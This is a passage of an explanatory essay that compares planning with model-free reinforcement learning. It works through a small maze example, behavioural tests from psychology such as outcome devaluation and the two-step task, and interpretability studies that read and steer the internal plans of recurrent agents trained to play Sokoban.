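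If agents can find out only by visiting C, they all lose the first run. An agent that uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 also loses the second, because on the first run it updates "right" before it reaches C, using the old value of 10 for "up". The estimate for "right" falls to −1 only when the agent passes through B again. The agent would lose three runs with a learning rate of 0.5 and seventeen with a rate of 0.1.

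A background planner can make that second correction without moving. After the first run, its estimate for "up" is already 0, and one imagined step from S to B lowers its estimate for "right" to −1. If it draws ten imagined steps at random from the maze's five state-action pairs, it has about an 11 per cent chance of missing that step and losing another run. An agent that searches from S with the corrected model also goes left on the second run.

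| Method | Runs lost if the agent must visit C | Runs lost if it sees C emptied |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, learning rate 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from the total of each whole run, learning rate 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background planning, with enough imagined steps | 1 | 0 |
| Search | 1 | 0 |

Speed alone is a poor sign of planning. The agent in the second row has no model, yet it relearns as fast as the planners when all of them have to visit C. When the run ends, it sets its estimate for "right" to the discounted total it received, −1.

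The planners do better if they see someone empty C beforehand, because they can correct their models. The searching agent calculates −1 for "right" and goes left at once. The background planner has to simulate going up at B before going right at S, so it may act on old values if it must choose immediately. The two learners can't use what they saw until they experience the change themselves. An agent that loses no runs hasn't necessarily searched, because an agent with a successor representation could also change its stored reward for C and go left.

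An agent that uses experience replay still has to visit C, and even then replay may not help. The agent's memory still contains earlier runs in which C gave 10, and replaying one of them would restore the wrong estimate. The agent needs to discard old steps or prefer recent ones.

### What still separates them

Planning and model-free learning can use the same update rule, but they differ in where the data come from, whether the agent needs a model to get the data, whether it concentrates its computation on the present state, and whether it keeps the result.

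| Method | Source of the data | Needs a model? | Concentrates on the present state? | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real steps | No | No | The values |
| Dyna | Real and imagined steps | Yes | No | The values and the model |
| Dyna-2 | Real and simulated games | Yes | Yes, in its simulations | The permanent memory |
| AlphaZero in a match | Simulated moves | Yes, the rules | Yes | No change to its network |
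| AlphaZero in training | Simulated moves and games against itself | Yes, the rules | Yes, in each search | A network trained to copy the search |
| TTT-Discover | Scored attempts at one problem | No, but it needs a way to score attempts | Yes, on one problem | The best solution |

These properties don't always occur together, so whether an agent changes its weights is a poor test of whether it is learning for the future. AlphaZero runs the same kind of search in a match as in training, but the search leaves a lasting change in the policy only during training. TTT-Discover changes its model's weights, but the changed model has no further use once it has produced a good solution.

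Cannell describes the update accurately but leaves out the model, which matters most when C changes. His description also removes some of the tension between his two remarks. A planner can be a fast learner and still explore branches that its stored values do not cover, because its model supplies examples of those branches. But if planning works by learning from imagined steps, we cannot deny that a Q-value estimates consequences just because it was learned.

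### Fast learning without evident search

Some networks learn very quickly and give no outward sign of planning. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues trained such a network on many related tasks with a model-free method. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that its activity carried over from one step to the next, and it received its last action and reward as input. After they fixed its weights, it could still adapt to a new task of the same kind, because its activity held information about what had happened so far.

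Suppose someone trains such a network on the small maze in episodes of ten runs. In half of the episodes C holds 10 throughout, and in the other half it is empty. A run to the right yields 3.5 on average, slightly less than the 3.6 for going left, but it also reveals what C holds. An agent that goes right once and then picks the better side can expect 3.5 + 9 × 5.8 = 55.7 over the episode, compared with 36 for always going left. A well-trained network should therefore go right first and switch to the left if C is empty. It would lose one run, like the planners, without any change to its weights.

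This is a better example of quickly updating the decision function than tree search is. But the network only has to follow a simple rule, to keep going right after finding the 10 and go left after finding nothing, which it can do without simulating any runs. So a system can learn fast without planning. The network also needed many episodes to learn how to respond to a single visit that found nothing.

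A change that never occurred in training is more informative. If someone moves the 10 from C to D while the agent watches, a planner that corrects its model will go right and then down. The network has had no reason to learn this response. With enough variety in its training, however, it might learn to deal with such changes, for instance by learning to search internally. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning inside an agent trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. If an agent shows no evident search, that may only be because nobody has examined its internal workings.

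### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, draws a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A *direct* optimiser works out the best response when it meets a situation, as a planner with tree search does. An *amortised* optimiser learns a mapping from situations to solutions in advance and then applies it. In notation close to what a commenter suggested, the two choose

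Direct: a = the action that maximises U(s, a), calculated for the present s

Amortised: a = f(s; φ), with φ fitted earlier to a set of examples

where U(s, a) is how good action a is in situation s, f is a function such as a neural network, and φ stands for its weights.

Training takes a lot of computation once, but each later answer then takes little. Suppose it takes 400 units of computation to learn a maze, 1 unit to look up an answer and 4 to search for one. Learning then takes less computation in total once the system has made 134 decisions. If the maze changes more often than that, searching takes less.

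Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisers would reach different answers even with unlimited computation. The direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortised one would find the best statistical account of the solutions in its data, which may not include the best solution. Suppose a network learns from 100 recorded runs through the maze, 80 to the right and 20 to the left. If it fits the data perfectly, it goes right 80 per cent of the time, even after someone empties C, whereas a direct optimiser with a correct model always goes left.

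This contrast fits networks that imitate their data better than it fits Q-learning. With enough memory and enough varied experience of an unchanging maze, a Q-learner learns the exact values and so makes the same choices as a perfect planner. A commenter raised a similar doubt, asking whether the limit still holds if the extra computation can be used to generate the dataset. AlphaZero does this by training its network on the results of its own searches, so more searching produces better examples. The direct optimiser's limit also depends on an accurate model, because even unlimited search only finds the best solution according to the model.

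Millidge argues that a direct optimiser with enough computation can behave arbitrarily differently from anything it did before, whereas an amortised one is limited by how far its network generalises. He therefore expects amortised systems to stay closer to their past behaviour and to be safer overall. One commenter replied that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution, and that this alone doesn't make a system benign. The objection is fair, because a network trained on the choices of a dangerous planner would stay close to dangerous behaviour.

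Most working systems combine planning with learned policies or values, as AlphaGo did when it searched using learned policy and value networks. Millidge observes that people shift between the two depending on how novel a task is and how tired or busy they are, while programs usually combine them in a fixed way. The version of Thinker that learned when to end its search is a partial exception.

Another commenter gave a clear example of the difference between the methods. Suppose developers have a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. They can have the language model write many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or they can use the scores to train the language model, so that it writes a good answer the first time. Both methods optimise for the same score, but direct optimisation repeats the work for every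 question, whereas training is done beforehand and its effect lasts.

### A spectrum with search depth as the dial

Some readers of Millidge's post saw direct and amortised optimisation as the ends of a spectrum. A Q-network does a little direct optimisation when it picks the action with the highest value. It does a little more if it looks one step ahead and then uses its values. If it searches to the end of every run, it no longer needs the values. For example, the agent in the maze can read the 8 from its table, calculate it from the value of B, or calculate it from the reward at C.

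van Hasselt and colleagues turned this dial in a small experiment. An agent had to find its way through a grid of four rooms. It learned Q-values and a model from experience, and at each move it searched forwards from its current position to a fixed depth and used the Q-values beyond that. At depth zero, it was an ordinary Q-learner. With deeper search, it needed fewer steps in total to complete 100 episodes.

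They suggest that models may be more useful for choosing the next action in this way than for training values on imagined forward steps. Suppose the model contains a shortcut that doesn't exist. An agent that plans its next move with this model may walk to the shortcut, find a wall and correct the model. It wastes some time but doesn't treat the imagined shortcut as experience. A Dyna agent with the same mistake may write the shortcut's false value into its table and spread it to other states. Replay can't replace a model for choosing the next action, because in a rich world the current state will rarely match a stored one exactly, and the memory contains only what followed the actions the agent took.

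The distinction is still useful even though it is a spectrum. Search depth measures how much an agent calculates when it chooses, but two agents with the same depth can differ in how good their values and models are. A recurrent network may also do calculations that we can't count in steps of lookahead. And if a network has learned to search internally, its training was amortised but its choices are partly direct, so we have to say whether we are describing the training or the choices.

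### Having a model and rolling it out

Millidge and Byrnes disagreed over what counts as "model-based" in the brain. Byrnes calls the whole brain a model-based reinforcement learner and treats the cortex, its outer layer, as the model. Millidge reserves the term for systems that use a model to choose actions through explicit *rollouts*, or imagined sequences of future steps. He doesn't think the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions, work this way, but he thinks the prefrontal cortex has learned to do so to some extent.

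Byrnes replied that the difference was terminological. He agreed that programs described as model-based very often roll their models out one time step at a time, and that the brain has no built-in procedure for this, though people may learn it as a strategy. But he thought the practice reflected a habit among AI researchers, and saw no reason to include it in the definition. Another participant pointed out that a model can also help an agent learn. The agent might use its model to judge how well an action turned out, but still choose the next action by a simple learned rule.

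Whether a Dyna agent counts as model-based depends on the definition. Suppose the agent spends all night updating its table from imagined runs through the maze, then chooses from the table all day. In Byrnes's usage it is model-based, because it has a model and has used it to improve every value in the table, but in Millidge's usage its daytime choices are model-free. If someone empties C at noon while the agent watches, it will still go right in the afternoon unless it updates its table first. An observer who wants to predict its behaviour therefore needs to know when it uses its model, as well as whether it has one.

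## Testing behaviour from outside

In a maze that never changes, a planner with a good model and a learner with accurate values behave alike. To tell them apart, an observer has to change something that should affect their choices differently, then watch what the agent does before it experiences the effects of the change, because after that a learner can correct its values too. Psychologists devised most of these tests to separate habits from what they call goal-directed behaviour. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes a textbook in which habits are controlled by what comes before an action and goal-directed behaviour is controlled by the action's consequences.

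### Making the outcome worthless

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test, *outcome devaluation*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. They withhold the pellets during this test because a rat that pressed, ate and felt disgusted could learn from that to press less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that devaluing the pellets should directly reduce pressing only if the rat knows that pressing brings pellets and can judge them by its present needs.

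In the small maze, suppose the agent has become ill from eating the same kind of food as C holds elsewhere, so that food is now worth nothing to it, while E holds a different food. The loss of value has the same effect as emptying C, so a planner that knows of the change goes left, while a Q-learner still goes right.

A rat that is full or queasy may press a lever less regardless of what the lever delivers. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the usual remedy, which is to train two actions that bring different foods and devalue only one of the foods. The experiment in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) instead let mice drink for 45 minutes before each test, either the flavour they had earned by pressing or another one. They drank about the same amount of each, but mice with limited training pressed less after drinking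 the flavour they had earned.

In the classic result, moderately trained rats press a lever less once its food reward has been devalued, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. The lever and the food are the same in both cases, so the test shows whether an action is sensitive to the food's value at a certain stage of training, but it doesn't show whether the animal is a planner or acts from habit in general.

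Researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect of extra training in people. Tricomi and colleagues found it in 2009 with 31 participants, who pressed keys for snacks over one day or three. De Wit and colleagues then made five attempts, including two repeats of that experiment, and all five failed. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Those with more training did not show a stronger habit of pressing to protect the disconnected wrist.

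*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that habits grew with training in a phone game. However, the most engaged players, who had more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour, which fits poorly with the usual practice of equating habits with model-free learning. These problems mostly concern how habits form. When an agent passes the test, we can still infer that its choice took account of the outcome's current value.

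A planner can fail the test if the devaluation is too weak. Going right in the maze remains the better choice as long as C is worth more than about 5.1. If the value the agent places on the food there falls only from 10 to 6, a planner still goes right, because that choice is worth 4.4 and the alternative 3.6. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that deficient devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. An experimenter should therefore check separately that the agent no longer wants the outcome, for instance by offering it freely.

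A learner can pass without planning if its state includes its own hunger. If it has often run the maze both hungry and full, it may have stored separate values for the two conditions, which would let it go left when full.

Time pressure limits planning, which may expose habits, but it doesn't provide a measure of habit that is independent of the task. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), participants had to withhold a practised response to cues for an outcome that had lost its value, with at most 1.2 seconds between seeing the cue and the moment to respond. The paper reports that the results diverged from those of response remapping, in which people have to give new responses to familiar cues.

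### Changing where actions lead

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth but not how to get it. Experimenters can instead change what an action brings about, for example by making a lever press prevent a reward. A rat that acts for the food should stop pressing, and a rat with a habit should carry on. But the rat experiences the new arrangement as it presses, so a rat with a habit will also stop eventually, and the result depends on how quickly the rat stops. This test has also failed to detect habits in people, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

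In 1930, Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Charles Honzik built a maze with three routes to food. The short and middle routes shared their last stretch, while the long one was separate. When they blocked the shared stretch, rats that met the block on the short route mostly went back and took the long route without trying the middle one. A Q-learner would have tried the middle route next, because it had the next-highest value. The rats' choice is informative because they skipped a route that used to lead to food and that they had not yet found blocked. Reaching the food despite a block is much weaker evidence of a model, since a program that always follows the wall on its right can do that without one.

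Tolman and Honzik also demonstrated *latent learning*, learning that does not show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it. Some rats found food at the end of a complicated maze every day, and others never did. A third group found none until the eleventh day. The next day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food all along. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues cite latent learning and devaluation as evidence of planning.

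Suppose the agent has wandered the small maze at random while every room was empty. A Q-learner has learned only that taking the right passage gives a reward of −1, so it values "right" at −1 and "left" at 0. If someone then puts it in C, where it finds food worth 10, and returns it to S, it will go left, whereas a planner with the same experience calculates 8 for "right" and goes right.

A successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state, also passes this test. The agent has learned from wandering to expect 0.45 discounted visits to C after going right, so it values "right" at −1 + 0.45 × 10 = 3.5. Tolman's rats also had to run to the food themselves, so a learner that credits a whole run with its result could have improved a little after one rewarded run, though a learner that carries value back one move per run would have needed many such runs.

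### The two-step task

An experimenter can surprise an animal with a devalued food or a blocked passage only a few times. Daw and colleagues designed a task that separates learners from planners on every trial. Participants first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called X and Y. X led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue one otherwise, and Y did the reverse. On either screen, participants chose again between two options and could win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly throughout, so participants had to keep learning.

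Suppose a participant estimates both screens at 0.5, chooses X, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, a model-free learner that credits its first choice with the result raises X from 0.5 to 0.75 and chooses X again. A planner raises its estimate of the blue screen to 0.75 instead. X is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and Y is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the planner switches to Y. The four possible trials give each strategy its own signature:

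| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Won, after the usual screen | repeat | repeat |
| Won, after the unusual screen | repeat | switch |
| Did not win, after the usual screen | switch | switch |
| Did not win, after the unusual screen | switch | repeat |

The 17 participants, who each made about 200 first choices, behaved partly like learners and partly like planners. On average, they were more likely to repeat a choice after winning, as a learner would be, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, as it would for a planner. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight was 61 per cent for the model-free values and 39 per cent for the model-based ones.

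Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both model-based and model-free predictions, in proportions that matched each participant's choices. Researchers had thought it reflected only model-free predictions. Daw and colleagues take the result as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner in the brain, so the two weights may describe a more integrated process.

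### Habits that imitate planning

The original task gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-free agent won on 55.8 per cent of trials, a planner on 55.7 per cent and an agent choosing at random on 50 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also reports simulations of this task in which planning brings no gain. A person who shows no sign of planning in it may have found that planning doesn't help.

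People who are told in advance how the task works plan to some extent even when planning brings no extra reward, but animals are less willing to make the effort. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which planning earns more reward. Each choice leads to its usual screen 80 per cent of the time, and there is no second choice to make. The chance of winning is 80 per cent on one screen and 20 per cent on the other, and these chances swap from time to time. In this version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4 per cent.

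But in this version the model-free agent also appeared to plan. It was more likely to repeat its choice after winning on the usual screen than after winning on the unusual one, even though its learning rule did not use the screen. This happened because wins on the usual screen mostly followed correct choices, and when the agent chose correctly it usually already had a strong preference, so it tended to repeat those choices anyway. Akam and colleagues confirmed that this false signature of planning disappears if the analysis also accounts for whether each choice was correct. The planner's signature remains after this correction but shrinks by about a third.

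The correction doesn't help with more elaborate habits. Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" agent treats the end of one trial as a cue for the next. After a win on the pink screen it chooses X, after a win on blue it chooses Y, and after a loss on either screen it makes the opposite choice. It learned these four responses by model-free trial and error and can keep using them unchanged, yet they produce every entry in the planner's column of the table. Overtrained animals could plausibly learn such a habit, since animals readily learn to use sights and sounds as cues.

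Looking further back than the last trial can distinguish this agent from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choices, whereas a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials. It is harder to tell a planner from an agent that keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently better and has a fixed response for each possibility. This agent wins about as often as the planner and, in the same analysis, its choices depend on earlier trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting a model of each agent to the data and comparing the fits.

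A better remedy is to change the task so that fixed responses stop working. In the version in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), the usual and unusual screens occasionally change places. A win on pink then no longer always favours X, and an agent has to keep track of where X leads. Such changes need care because altering the task's structure also alters the pattern of choices expected from each strategy, as *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) points out.

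### Catching a successor representation

An agent with a successor representation passes devaluation tests and looks like a planner in the two-step task, so telling it apart from a planner requires a change to the task that it can't handle. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek et al., 2017) tested two kinds of change with 58 people who played twenty short games. In each game, participants first learned sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards. They then saw the sequences again from the middle picture onwards. In some games the rewards at the end had changed places, in others the middle pictures now led to each other's endings, and in the rest nothing had changed. Finally, participants said which starting picture they preferred.

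The new rewards and the new transitions changed the value of the starting pictures equally, so a planner should adjust equally to both. A model-free learner should adjust to neither, because participants had not gone through the new sequences from the start. An agent with a successor representation should adjust only to the new rewards, because its expected visits from the starting pictures are out of date. People adjusted more to the new rewards than to the new transitions (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also adjusted to the new transitions far more than in games with no change (t = 9.05, p < 0.001), which a successor representation alone cannot explain. Momennejad and colleagues attributed the results to a mixture of a successor representation and planning. Participants also took longer to answer after a change in transitions, when planning would have been most useful.

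Perhaps people learn new transitions more slowly than new rewards. To test this, Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment that included *policy revaluation*, a change in rewards that calls for a different choice halfway along. Swapping the contents of C and D in the maze is a change of this kind, and it caused the agent with a successor representation to go left by mistake. People in the experiment found policy revaluation harder than an ordinary change of reward.

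Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, did not find this difficulty. In a larger version of the task, 130 light drinkers looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment. They coped with policy revaluation about as well as with ordinary changes of reward. When the transitions changed, they switched routes no more often than in a control condition where the best route stayed the same.

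This pattern fits a planner that learns transitions slowly. It also fits an agent that learned its expected visits as if it chose at random, because that agent expects to visit both C and D. If the good dish in the maze held 12 instead of 10, this agent would value "right" at −1 + 0.45 × 12 = 4.4, against 3.6 for "left", whichever of the two rooms the dish was in. So after the dishes changed places, it would go right and then down.

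Musial and colleagues favour a version of this second explanation, combined with model-free learning, but accept that their data don't settle the matter. Part of their evidence is that participants answered faster after a change of transitions (529 milliseconds on average) than after a change of reward (576 milliseconds). A planner that had to recalculate shouldn't be faster. But Momennejad and colleagues found that participants were slower after a change of transitions, so response times are weak evidence for either account.

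An agent can also pass a reward-change test by planning in the background during a rest, without searching at the moment of choice. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) tested this with a reward-change task in 24 people. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) mentions some evidence that distracting people at the moment of choice does not affect how well they adapt to changed rewards. If they were searching at that moment, distraction should make them worse. A test for search in particular should therefore vary both the time between the reward change and the choice and the time allowed for the choice itself.

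### Predictions for the maze

The most direct way to change where actions lead in the maze is to swap the exits from B, so that "up" leads to D and "down" leads to C. Suppose the agent sees the swap but does not go through either exit. A planner adds the new layout to its model. It still calculates a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for going right, but at B it now goes down. A Q-learner goes right and then up, as before, and finds nothing.

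The agent with a successor representation makes the same mistake. It still expects one visit to C after going up from B, because it has no record of single steps that it could correct by watching. All these agents go right at S, so an observer who looked only at the first move could not tell them apart.

The table shows what each agent does on its first run after a change and the total discounted reward it gets. Before the change, all of the agents went right and then up.

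| Agent | Food at C made worthless | Exits from B swapped | Contents of C and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Right, up: −1 | Right, up: −1 | Right, up: −1 |
| Q-learner | Right, up: −1 | Right, up: −1 | Right, up: −1 |
| Successor representation, with new rewards known | Left: 3.6 | Right, up: −1 | Left: 3.6 |
| Tree search, with an updated model | Left: 3.6 | Right, down: 8 | Right, down: 8 |

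The last two columns pose the same practical problem, because the 10 is now behind "down" in both. The planner behaves the same way in both, but the agent with a successor representation goes up in one and avoids the right side in the other. No single column distinguishes all the agents, but devaluation followed by either swap distinguishes the planner from the rest.

The fixed policy and the Q-learner behave differently only once they get feedback. The fixed policy keeps earning −1 on every run. With a learning rate of 1, the Q-learner stops going right after two runs in all three cases. After either swap, it may then keep going left for 3.6 until exploration takes it back to B.

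The results also depend on how the agent learns about the change. If the tester placed the agent with the successor representation at B and let it try the swapped exits, it would correct its expected visits from B and later go down correctly. To distinguish it from a planner then, the tester would need a change that affects the best first move, such as making both exits lead to D. The agent's expected visits from S would still include C, so it would go right and get −1, while a planner would go left.

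### Programs with frozen weights

A Q-network with frozen weights behaves like the fixed policy in the table, so feedback during the test won't affect its weights. Feedback can still alter memory, such as the activity of a recurrent network or the text in a language model's context. The tester should clear the memory between runs or count only the first choice after the change.

Devaluation is harder to apply to a trained program than it looks. The program usually receives no reward when people use it, so it can't detect a change to the scoring rule. A planner that searches using frozen reward and value networks would therefore fail the test, just as a Q-network would. The tester has to include the change in what the program observes, for example through a visible mark on the dish or a written instruction. Experimenters do something similar when they tell people that an outcome has lost its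 value.

How to interpret the result depends on what the program saw in training. If marked dishes were always worthless, avoiding them may be a learned response. If no dish ever had a mark, the program could not have learned what one means, so failure shows little. The most informative change combines familiar things in a new way. For instance, a program might have seen marked dishes and rooms with different exits in training, but never a mark on the dish at C.

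The swap raises a similar difficulty for programs that search. The tester has to show the program the new layout if it builds its model from its observations, or edit its rules if they are built in. Latent learning makes sense as a test only if the program can store what it found while wandering.

The two-step task is the easiest to misread. A network that sees only the current screen can't respond to the last trial. A network with memory may have learned the reward-as-cue responses, which work with fixed weights and produce the same pattern of choices as planning. A tester could train this network with X usually leading to pink, then reverse this without warning and let the network observe a few transitions. The learned responses would now be wrong, so correct choices would be better evidence that the network keeps track of where its actions lead. But if training also included reversals,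 the network may have learned a fixed response to those too.

### Reading a failure

When an agent fails one of these tests, it did not make effective use of a model for that choice. It may still have one. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe an agent that knows the layout and decides, before each further step of search, whether the step is worth the time. Searching is worthwhile only if it might change the agent's choice. If the best action leads the second-best by d, and one more step of search would shift the estimate for the best action by an amount with standard deviation s, the expected gain is

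s · φ(d/s) − d · Φ(−d/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−d/s) is the area under it below −d/s. In the maze, "right" leads "left" by 8 − 3.6 = 4.4. Early in training, when its stored values are unreliable, s might be 4, and the gain from looking further along the right-hand route is about 0.27. After more training, s might be 2 and the gain only 0.01. If a step of search costs 0.1 in lost time, the agent searches in the first case but relies on its stored values in the second.

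Suppose C now loses its value while the agent's confidence in its stored values stays the same. The agent doesn't consider the search worthwhile, so it goes right and fails the devaluation test, even though its model is accurate. Sezener and colleagues propose this as the reason animals shift from goal-directed behaviour to habit as training continues. On their account, an overtrained rat may still know what the lever brings.

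The setting can also matter. When Musial and colleagues had other participants do the same task in a virtual bar, collecting drinks instead of cash, both light and heavy drinkers seemed to rely more on model-free choice. Failing to plan in the bar would therefore have been weak evidence that such people couldn't plan in the apartment.

A tester can investigate a failure by lowering the penalty for search or raising the penalty for mistakes. If the penalty for each search step were 0.005 instead of 0.1, the well-trained agent in the maze would search further, find that C was worthless and go left. An agent that passes after such a change already had a usable model, but one that still fails may also have a model, because the tester may not have found the conditions under which the agent uses it.

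## Looking for planning inside a trained network

If an agent is a neural network, researchers can study its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, as well as its behaviour. This is useful because a model-free agent might learn to plan internally, as Cannell allowed, and its code would not show whether it had.

### Four levels of evidence

Suppose someone trains a network on many mazes by a model-free method and then puts it at S in the small maze, where C holds 10 and E holds 4. The network goes right and then up. A researcher might find any of four things in its activations from before the first move.

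| Level | What the researcher finds at S |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The activations show that the agent will end up at C |
| Revision | What they show changes while the network computes, for example from E to C |
| Control | If the researcher alters them to show E, the agent goes left |
| Comparison | They represent both routes, and the agent goes right because they favour that route |

Prediction is the weakest evidence of planning. Researchers usually test for it with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something from a learned weighted sum of activations. Anyone who has watched the agent can tell from a picture of the maze that it will end up at C, and a probe might do the same if the activations contain a copy of the picture. The probe therefore has to predict better than one trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Even then, the probe may have found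 something that the network computes but never uses, and only a test of control can rule that out.

A network can show prediction, revision and control while considering only one route. It might represent "right, then up", correct the second step and act on the result, without representing the route on the left. Only comparison is evidence that a network explores different branches of the state tree, as Cannell required. To show comparison, the network has to represent the later steps of both routes, and those steps have to affect which route it takes. Rating the first moves is not enough, because an ordinary Q-network rates "left" at 3.6 and "right" at 8 without any search.

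### An agent that benefits from waiting

Most of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this puzzle. Its recurrent network has a set of activations for every square of the board and updates each set from those of neighbouring squares. The version that most later work examines has three layers and makes three passes through them, called *ticks*, before each move. The activations carry over to the next move. The agent learned by a model-free method, with no model of the game and no search procedure. It trained on up to 900,000 levels with four boxes each and solved 99 per cent of new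 levels of ordinary difficulty.

Guez and colleagues then made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move. Neither the board nor the weights changed, but the agents' results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network did not benefit.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They looked for an agent that copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time, and theirs did all three. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. But the benefit from extra time doesn't show what the network does with that time, so this result alone reaches none of the four levels.

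### Reading the agent's plan

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks. They guessed that it would represent its plan square by square, so they trained probes for two concepts. The first is whether the agent will step onto a given square later in the level, and from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

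An observer can only check these answers once the level is over, so a probe that gets them right earlier has found a prediction the network made. The probes had just 160 weights and used the activations at a single square. They did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its prediction about a square at that square.

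The probes give an arrow, or none, for every square, so Bush and colleagues could draw the agent's plan as a map and watch it develop from tick to tick. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew in the same tick. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down into a corridor, which would have cut it off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the agent planned to send two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

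If the agent waited for five steps, its plan predicted its later actions steadily better. A further test used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to solve that many when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the plan grows backwards from the far end and takes longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor.

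To test control, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference it took the shorter option. They then altered the activations at chosen squares:

g′ = g + w

where g stands for the activations at a square and w for the weights that the probe had learned for a particular answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way round.

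| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The same, with a random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| The same, with a random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Results varied widely between random probes, but the trained probes did much better on average. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, so the agent worked out the rest. They also examined the agent at 50 points early in its training and found that it gained more from waiting when probes could read its plan more accurately.

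Prediction, revision and control are all well supported here. Bush and colleagues go further and say the process resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal along many paths at once. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from the maps, which show a better plan replacing a bad one. But a network that keeps repairing a single plan until it no longer meets an obstacle could produce the same maps.

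In a test directly relevant to Cannell's remark about new branches, Bush and colleagues removed a wall after the level had started, which opened a shorter route for a box. The agent switched to the new route in three of the five levels they illustrate and kept to its old plan in the other two. It seemed to adapt more reliably when a new wall blocked its planned route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

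### Two routes at once

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, studies the same kind of agent. It distinguishes having a plan from searching, which also requires comparing several plans and choosing the best.

The researchers found strong evidence of a plan. On hard levels, a probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Altering the activations changed the agent's action as intended in 49 per cent of cases, or 83 per cent if success in any of the three other directions counted. The agent tended to resist changes that would obviously trap a box. When the researchers stopped altering the activations, it usually went back to a better plan.

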